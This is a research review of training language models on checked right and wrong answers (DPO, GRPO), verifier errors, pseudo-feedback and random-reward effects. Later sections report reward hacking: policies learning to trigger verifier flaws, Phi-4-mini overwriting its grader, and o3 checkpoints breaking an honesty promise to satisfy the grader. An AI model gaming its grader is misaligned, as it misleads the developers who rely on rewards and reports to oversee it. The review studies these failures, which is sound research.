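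A single pair of right and wrong answers doesn't show how often the policy succeeds. Two right answers out of eight allow 12 such pairs, and so do six out of eight. GRPO uses the success rate, but its update is equally strong in these two cases because the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.433 in both.

GRPO also discards the scale of the reward. If the reward for a right answer were 10 instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation would both be ten times larger and the advantages would stay the same. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that with groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters. A correctness label gives each answer a numerical score, but GRPO turns these scores into a comparison between answers to the same problem.

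In practice, whether the answers come from the current policy seems to matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs, with online DPO, which keeps making new pairs from the policy's latest answers. Online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and both did much better than offline DPO. A version of DPO that refreshed its pairs less often came close to the fully online methods. These results held for tasks with and without a verifier.

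Training on a whole group of right and wrong solutions works slightly better than training on one pair per problem. Leng and colleagues' Qwen3 model averaged between 46.6% and 47.6% with whole groups, compared with 45.7% with single pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a finding that GRPO works about as well with two answers per problem as with sixteen. These results are compatible. Leng and colleagues show that averaging over all the pairs in a group gives the same update, on average, as picking one pair at random, but with less noise. Training on more problems can also reduce noise.

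Problems of medium difficulty are the most useful for both routes. In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a small model attempt each problem 100 times, then trained it with DPO on different subsets of the problems. Training only on problems it solved 12.5% to 87.5% of the time worked slightly better than training on all of them, while training only on easier or only on harder problems worked much worse. Using the whole sampling budget on the middle group improved the results further.

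### Training without reference answers

Both routes need verdicts, but many problems have no reference answer or tests. Developers can generate substitutes, known as pseudo-feedback. For a mathematics problem, they can treat the policy's most common answer as the right one. If five of eight attempts at the counting problem give 400, those five count as right. But if most attempts leave out the step of adding back the multiples of 10, training will reward the wrong answer, 301.

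Programs are harder to vote on because two correct programs may have no lines in common. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, solved this by voting on what the programs do:

1. A language model writes a set of test inputs for the problem.
2. The policy, or a stronger model, writes several programs.
3. The computer runs every program on every input, and the most common output for each input becomes the expected output.

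These tests then grade new programs. Since some of the tests are wrong, there may be no program that passes them all. The team therefore accepted a pair of programs if the better one passed a large enough share of the tests and clearly beat the other.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model this way on problems from APPS, a dataset of programming exercises. The model had solved 15.4% of the test problems after learning to imitate correct programs. Training with the dataset's own tests raised this to 16.9%, and training with tests based on the model's own programs raised it to 17.4%. Yet only 62.7% of those generated tests agreed with a known correct program.

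Jiao and colleagues attribute the result to the number of tests. The dataset had about five per training problem, while the generated sets had about ten and could catch more faulty programs. When the team cut the generated tests to the original number, the score fell to 14.8%, lower than before this training. Tests based on GPT-4o's programs were more accurate (82.4% agreed with a correct program) and led to a score of 17.9%. After two more rounds with additional problems, both versions reached 19.1%.

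In mathematics, the team first used GPT-4o's answers as the reference, which raised Mathstral-7B's MATH score from 61.4% to 66.7%. Two rounds of training on the model's own majority answers then raised it to 68.6%, and a third didn't help. Majority answers can't correct an error that most of the samples share, and longer training on them can make a model collapse.

### Do the labels have to be right?

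Since training can succeed with so many faulty tests, it may not depend much on correct labels. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposing the Delta* by labelling pairs of solutions in every possible way. They collected right and wrong solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter one. Before this training, the larger model scored 91.2% on a 500-problem sample of MATH and averaged about 71.1% across the team's mathematics benchmarks.

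| Preferred solution | Rejected solution | Mathematics | Other science and technical questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| Right | Right | 71.9–73.0% | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9% | 57.09% |
| Wrong | Right | 71.9–73.0% | 56.63% |

Training the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, as is usual, worked best, but the model improved at mathematics under all four pairings, even when it was trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones. Outside mathematics, it scored slightly higher when the rejected solution was wrong. The team takes this as a sign that learning to avoid flawed reasoning transfers better than learning to imitate good reasoning.

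Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to the gains but doesn't dominate them, and that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Their other experiments support this. They paired solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model with solutions by a 3-billion-parameter one, and always labeled the larger model's solution as the preferred one, without checking any answers. DPO on these pairs worked about as well as DPO on verified right and wrong solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far more capable model. Imitating the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the trained model worse, so with DPO it seems to have learned from the difference between the two weak models' solutions.

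The team then kept the 3-billion-parameter model's solutions as the rejected ones and took the preferred solutions from increasingly capable models. Mathematics scores changed little, but science and coding scores rose. A language-model judge rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including what the team calls step coherence, or whether each step followed from the last. The gap in step coherence between preferred and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points as the preferred solutions came from more capable models. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and step coherence was the most reliable quality for selecting pairs.

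But reasoning quality doesn't easily explain the most surprising result. A solution with a wrong answer usually has worse reasoning than one with the right answer, so training a model to prefer it should make the model reason worse. The judge rated pairs in which a stronger model wrote the preferred solution, whereas one model wrote every solution in the four-way test. Something else may have caused part of the gain in that test, such as exposure to another model's style.

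Part of it may also be an artefact of how the team selected models. The best and worst pairings differ by only 1.1 points, and the worst is only 0.8 points above the starting model. For each run, the team kept the best-performing version of the model from before training converged, which tends to raise scores slightly whatever the data.

The experiment also had one base model and a fixed set of pairs by a different model. Labels probably matter much more when a model trains on its own answers for a long time. In GRPO, swapping right and wrong would reverse the sign of every advantage, so each update would push the model away from its right answers. (Random rewards are another matter, and have raised some models' scores.)

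### More reliable, but less ready to admit errors

Training on correctness can make a model solve problems more consistently without solving many new ones. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models to write logical arguments that a program can check, first by imitation and then with DPO. At 4 billion parameters, the imitation-only and DPO versions had 7,213 solved problems in common, counting any problem solved at least once. The DPO version solved 25 others that the imitation-only version missed, and missed 8 that the imitation-only version solved. DPO more clearly improved how often the models succeeded on repeated attempts and how often the checker accepted their reasoning. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that post-training mostly changes when a model uses strategies it already has.

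A model can also become less likely to notice its mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to prefer right solutions to wrong ones on GSM8K. They then had the original and trained models solve 350 test problems and check their own answers. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.6% with training, but the share of errors that the model flagged fell from 67.8% (40 of 59) to 44.7% (21 of 47). The trained model therefore left more errors unflagged, 26 instead of 19, despite making fewer. These are small numbers from a single model, but the training pairs did not reward the model for doubting a wrong answer.

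### When a program can compare answers but can't find the best one

Some tasks fall between those with a single correct answer and those where people can only say which answer they prefer. A program can measure which of two pieces of code runs fewer instructions, but usually nobody knows whether a faster version exists. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) asked in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* whether such tasks call for a different training method.

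The paper divides six qualities of code into two groups. Correctness, security and freedom from "code smells" (signs of poor structure) have a best result that a program can confirm, such as passing every test, while efficiency, low complexity and conciseness have no such result. Automatic tools labelled most of the pairs, for example by counting instructions, tokens or possible paths through the program. No annotators judged the code, despite the paper's title.

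The team expected imitation of good code to be enough for the first three qualities, and DPO after imitation to help with the other three. They illustrate why with a model that gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The training data has only one pair, which prefers the first answer to the second. Imitation drives the first answer's probability to 1. DPO's objective is met once the second answer's probability reaches 0, which might leave the first at 0.2 and the third at 0.8. That makes the model worse if the third answer is a program with a bug, but better if it is a faster program missing from the data.

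They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 500 programming problems, with five attempts at each. A problem counted as solved if at least one program both passed all the tests and had the desired quality. They tested security on a separate benchmark. The table shows how many of the six models did better with each method.

| Quality | Imitation alone | Imitation, then DPO | Tied |
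| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Freedom from code smells | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Efficiency | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Low complexity | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Conciseness | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The prediction holds for correctness and code smells, and more weakly for efficiency and conciseness. It fails for complexity. Yin and colleagues suggest it may have failed there because DPO made some programs simpler but wrong. Among programs that passed the tests, adding DPO made the code more concise for all six models and more efficient for five. But many of the differences are small. For example, the largest model solved 27.0% of problems after imitation and 25.8% after DPO, a difference of six problems.

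Yin and colleagues' results for correctness also conflict with those of Xiong and colleagues, who found that DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions usually worked better than imitating the right ones. Xiong and colleagues took their pairs from the model being trained, whereas Yin and colleagues took theirs from human programmers and larger models. The source of the pairs may therefore matter as much as whether the task has a verifiable best answer.

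Yin and colleagues also propose Adaptive Preference Optimization, which adds the imitation and DPO losses together and shifts the weight from imitation to DPO as the model becomes more likely to write the preferred code. It beat imitation followed by DPO on efficiency in five of the six models. On correctness, it did worse than imitation alone in four models and tied in the other two.

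## How often is the automatic check wrong, and what does training make of its errors?

Both ways of training on right and wrong answers take the verifier's verdict as given. But a program that compares text with the reference answer to the counting problem, 400, might reject "four hundred", and a language model acting as judge might accept 301 because the working looks careful. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. They concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and repeat it. (A response counts as right here if its final answer is right, even if it got there by flawed steps.)

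### Error rates by kind of verifier

Programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86–93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35–58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the program had usually rejected these because of their language, formatting or notation.

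How often a verifier is wrong depends heavily on its settings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four widely used mathematics verifiers on reference answers rewritten without changing their value, collecting 307,420 verdicts. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, and two configurations of one library disagreed on half of them. One verifier also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A model's benchmark score therefore depends partly on the verifier's configuration, which researchers almost never report.

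Weak test suites make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. When researchers expanded HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, to 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by as much as 19–29%. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs in open-source projects, and on 28.5% of a sample of its tasks, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a wrong fix that passed the tests. Adding tests can instead cause correct programs to be rejected. Of the tests that language models wrote to repair such suites, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

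Language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with math-verify, a popular answer-matching program. The main benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response. The hard version has 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two.

| Answer type | math-verify | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
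| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 83.6% | 94.8% | 97.6% |
| Algebraic expression | 72.0% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Multiple choice | 19.4% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| Text | 8.6% | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| Hard version, all types | 32.5% | 72.6% | 71.8% |

A program that rejected everything would score 50% on each of the first four rows, so math-verify's lowest figures presumably count as errors the answers it couldn't read. The judges do well except on disputed cases. In the hard version, 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, because large models tended to accept wrong answers. Rejecting everything would score 70.9% there, barely worse than GPT-4o. Newer judges would probably do better.

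Judges can also approve responses that contain no solution. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Llama-3-70B approved short, generic texts of this kind 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 approved them 6.0% of the time. Error rates also vary with the model that wrote the responses. One judge that worked without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

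A proof checker such as Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. Suppose a translation of the counting problem accidentally required a number to be both below and above 1,000. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 301. An audit of five collections of formal problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that are trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

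### How errors shrink the signal

Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and m the false-negative rate, the share of right responses that it rejects. A right response then earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference between them is

J = 1 − f − m

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

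GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. If the policy solves a problem with probability s, the mean is

s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f = f + sJ

Subtracting this leaves an average of (1 − s)J for a right response and −sJ for a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − s and −s. Errors therefore multiply the average signal by J, and the false-positive rate affects that signal only through J. The derivation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is right, not on how it is written.

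*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests two verifiers on MATH-500, a sample of 500 competition problems. The table shows the size of the effect for each verifier. Its last three rows assume a problem that the policy solves a quarter of the time.

| | Perfect verifier | Answer-matching rule | Language-model judge |
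| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positives | 0% | 0% | 33.6% |
| False negatives | 0% | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| J | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Mean reward | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Average signal, right response | +0.75 | +0.67 | +0.38 |
| Average signal, wrong response | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.13 |

The judge rewards 46% of the policy's responses, and more than half of those are wrong. Training still favors right responses, because the judge accepts 83.8% of them and only 33.6% of wrong ones. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the figures slightly and leaves the gap between right and wrong responses at about 44% of its original size with the judge and about 93% with the rule.

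If both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the factor that measured how much annotators' random mistakes weaken preference data.

### Training under random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means over a whole training run. In their simplest model, the probability p of a wrong response to a problem changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

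where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong responses die out, and if it is below 0, they take over. The size of J affects only the speed, so a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. A policy that never solves a problem stays stuck whatever J is, because training has no right response to reinforce.

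Researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
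| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The two rows with a J of 0.3 also show that false positives cost more than false negatives. The formula suggests a reason. While the policy fails most problems, false positives scatter 1s among the 0s and raise σ to about 0.44, compared with 0.19 for false negatives alone, and a larger σ weakens the signal. (Rad and colleagues point instead to how fast the last errors disappear, but that part of their theory favours the verifier with false positives only.)

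The evidence that noise leaves the final result unchanged is weaker. These runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind. Rad and colleagues also show that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model makes training settle at a level that depends on J, so longer training wouldn't close the gap. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a direct test with two smaller Qwen2.5 models on grade-school problems. The gap persisted even when the researchers sampled many more responses per problem.

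Some models can learn even when many of the rewards are wrong. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems earned 1 and every right answer 0. With 40% of problems flipped, J is 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, where J is 0, the model didn't learn.

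Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust and collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The pattern of flips also matters. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of individual responses to do little harm. But in a later study of programming tasks, cited by Gupta and Joshi, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2.

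A wrong reference answer rewards the same wrong answer every time, so the error is not random from one check to the next. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of references wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those from training on correct references. Qwen tolerated 70% on mathematics and science, but Llama got worse at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's review found a steadier decline, from a loss of 1.5 points with 10% of references wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. The model can't learn a general way to exploit these errors, because no single way of answering triggers them across questions.

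### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built verifiers whose errors follow a pattern. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the correct answers, so the team could track true accuracy while rewarding the models with a faulty verifier.

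| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Plateau below the clean level |
| Accepts close answers on one side only | Worse than accepting both sides |
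| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | Plateau (64.3%) |
| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | Collapse (0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier) |

False negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected answers in English, Qwen started answering in Chinese and OLMo learned to fool the language detector.

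Because the check accepted close answers, its false positives meant that nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50. This left GRPO with almost no differences in reward between responses to learn from.

The two keywords had such different effects because of the habits that came with them. The polite opening didn't interfere with the arithmetic, but to include the name of the programming language, the model started writing code it couldn't run and making up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this effect with conditional advantage, the average advantage of responses that contain the trigger, computed from true verdicts. In further runs with three-token phrases as triggers, common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear.

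J can't explain this collapse. The keyword verifier never rejected a right answer, so J was at least 0 throughout, and under the theory of random errors progress should have been slow or absent. Accuracy fell because the verifier rewarded a way of answering that is almost never correct. The error rate at the start of training isn't a good guide to final accuracy either. A verifier that accepts close answers on only one side of the correct value makes strictly fewer errors than one that accepts them on both sides, but models trained with it learned to overestimate or underestimate, and their accuracy ended up lower.

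Researchers planted these errors, but policies also find errors that no one planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language-model judge in which 94% of the policy's responses became the same stock opening phrase. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. When a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that graded its code, it eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

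A policy doesn't always learn to exploit a flawed verifier. Weak tests for a set of simple Python exercises inflated the training reward by about 8 points but didn't change accuracy on other problems. The number of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit the weak tests.

### Why did random rewards raise some scores?

Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards, which have a J of 0 and should teach a model nothing, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

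Shao and colleagues suspect that random rewards can help because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how much a single update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, but the limit doesn't restrict increases for a token at 0.9, because 20% more would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems.

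*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and that clipping mainly makes the model's responses less varied. It attributes the gains to the model's strength, because a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame contamination, meaning that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue it.

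| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: right answer from the partial problem | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025): rest reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025): right answer from the partial problem | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A model probably couldn't do this without having seen the MATH-500 problems. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made it worse. They also found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only restored what the model could already do without that format.

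Contamination can't be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random rewards helped both Qwen and Llama on logic-style tasks that suited them, and concludes that the fit between model and task matters more than contamination alone. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards also improved OLMo-2's performance on synthetic word problems. OLMo-2's developers publish versions saved during training, so the team could compare the version from the end of pretraining with one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen, task-focused text. Both versions learned from the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each.

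| Author of the responses | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the quality of the responses can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates sometimes bring out an ability that a model has but rarely uses. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run raised the accuracy of a still later version from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

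Random rewards are less useful than the best runs suggest. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for 66.5 of the 72 points gained across all 16 runs, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. A developer would also need correct answers to tell which run had succeeded.

Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's large gain on MATH-500, but not the gains on synthetic problems. Researchers haven't settled how much clipping and model strength contribute, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The dispute also complicates Lv and colleagues' 72.02%, which comes from a Qwen model on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found that the same model could complete 21.2% of those problems from the first 60% of each. Lv and colleagues also reached a peak of 70.21% by rewarding phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking any answers, though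 accuracy later fell as the responses grew too long to finish. A rising score on an old benchmark therefore doesn't show that the reward carried useful information. A fairer test is to compare the result with a run that used random rewards, on problems newer than the model.

### Majority votes in long runs

Treating the policy's most common answer as correct can work surprisingly well at first. This method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2% in the study that introduced it as test-time reinforcement learning. At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. For example, suppose two of eight attempts at the counting problem give 301, which is wrong, and the other six give six different wrong answers. The method treats 301 as correct, but the other six responses still correctly get 0.

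This protection depends on the wrong answers being scattered, but training makes the policy's answers more alike. If all eight attempts end up giving the wrong answer 301, every reward is wrong. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. A study of several rewards that models generate for themselves found that all of them eventually led to collapse, within about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

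The damage may not show up in average accuracy. Across three models in one study, accuracy on single attempts stayed level or rose, but 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces many of the false rewards to answers that the model gives moderately often. When Qwen2.5-3B tried each MATH-500 problem 64 times, its most frequent answers were generally right and its rare ones mostly wrong, but those in between could be right or wrong. Leaving out these in-between answers reduces the errors, but it can't help when the model is consistently wrong.

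An outside check can help when a model trains on majority answers. In one study, a model trained only on majority answers that had passed a Lean proof averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. In another, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

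### Remedies and their measured gains

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for random errors on average. Cai and colleagues' "backward" correction in effect replaces each reward r with (r − f)/J, where f is the false-positive rate and J is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. For the MATH-500 judge, an accepted response counts as 1.32 and a rejected one as −0.67. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. GRPO would cancel this correction when it standardises the rewards, so researchers apply it afterwards. Dividing by a small J also magnifies chance variation. Cai and colleagues' "forward" correction avoids this problem and needs only the false-negative rate, which a small language model can estimate by rechecking some of the rule's rejections.

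Most of the gains below come from Gupta and Joshi's review.

| Remedy | Measured effect |
| --- | --- |
| Forward correction, planted false negatives | 31.2 instead of 20.4 on average |
| Corrections by Cai and colleagues, real verifiers | +1.2 to 2.8 points |
| Correction for a reward model's estimated errors | Up to +6.7 points on mathematics |
| Small language model rechecks the rule's rejections | +2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step |
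| Rule first, then a language model as verifier | +2.3 points for 25.7% more training time |
| Much more accurate answer checker | +0.8 points |
| Retraining a judge on texts that had fooled it | Prevented all eight collapses in the test |
| Securing the graders of tool-using agents | Successful exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% |
| Penalising responses whose internal activity resembles cheating | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0% |

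The third row comes from *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which applies the same idea to reward models as well as verifiers. Such corrections assume that errors are random. In one study, the forward correction failed when wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rate.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) combines the verifier's verdicts with a reward model's graded scores, so that partly correct or unusually phrased answers can earn some credit. How the two signals are combined presumably matters, since simply adding them made results worse in the Tülu 3 experiments.

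Rechecking rejections takes little compute and suits answer-matching programs, which reject too many correct answers, but it does nothing about false positives, the errors that cause collapse. Retraining a judge on known weaknesses helps, but a new search found other texts that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried switching periodically to a true verifier. Using it every tenth step was enough to make training that would have plateaued improve late instead, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

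### Learning to please the grader

Besides learning to trigger one error, a policy could learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what its developers want, such a policy behaves exactly like one that does what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved.

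They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these roles.

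| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version often stated in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader would reward. It broke the promise at nearly the same rate before it had seen any documents, so the larger change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The team found a similar trend in 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions sided with the grader against users or developers more often, while their choices between users and developers changed comparatively little.

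Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 points on average, while a version that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

The strength of the trend in o3 varied from test to test, and the results don't show how a released model with safety training would behave. But they suggest a problem that would remain even if every verdict during training were right. A model that tries to satisfy the grader would earn the same rewards as one that tries to do the task, and developers would see the difference only where the grader is wrong or absent.

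## What does a correct final answer leave unknown about reasoning and confidence?

Suppose a verifier never misjudges a final answer, so on the counting problem it accepts 400 in any notation and rejects everything else. It would still give full reward to this solution:

1. There are 999 positive integers below 1,000.
2. Of these, 499 are multiples of 2 and 100 are multiples of 5.
3. 999 − 499 − 100 = 400.

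There are actually 199 multiples of 5, so the solution subtracts 99 too few. It also fails to add back the 99 multiples of 10. The miscount alone would have led to 499 and the omission alone to 301, but the two errors cancel. GRPO then makes every token of this solution more likely, including the false count. A solution whose only mistake was in the last subtraction, giving 410, would earn a reward of 0.

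### How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected DeepSeek-R1's and QwQ-32B's solutions to 146 competition problems. Both models had been trained with rewards for final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read the solutions and judged the reasoning sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it.

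| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection from Nvidia | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Only half of the right answers had sound reasoning. The zero for the International Mathematical Olympiad is probably due to the type of question as well as its difficulty. A problem may ask for the largest number with some property. A model can often guess that number from small cases, but most of the work is proving that no larger number has the property. Guo and colleagues counted such guesses as flaws.

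Systems have become much better at olympiad problems since then. In July 2026, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). A year earlier, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

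Newer models also seem to get fewer right answers by luck. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those contained a false step. Most of these errors didn't affect the answer. In eight solutions, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an approach it later dropped. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were harmless slips in numbers or algebra.

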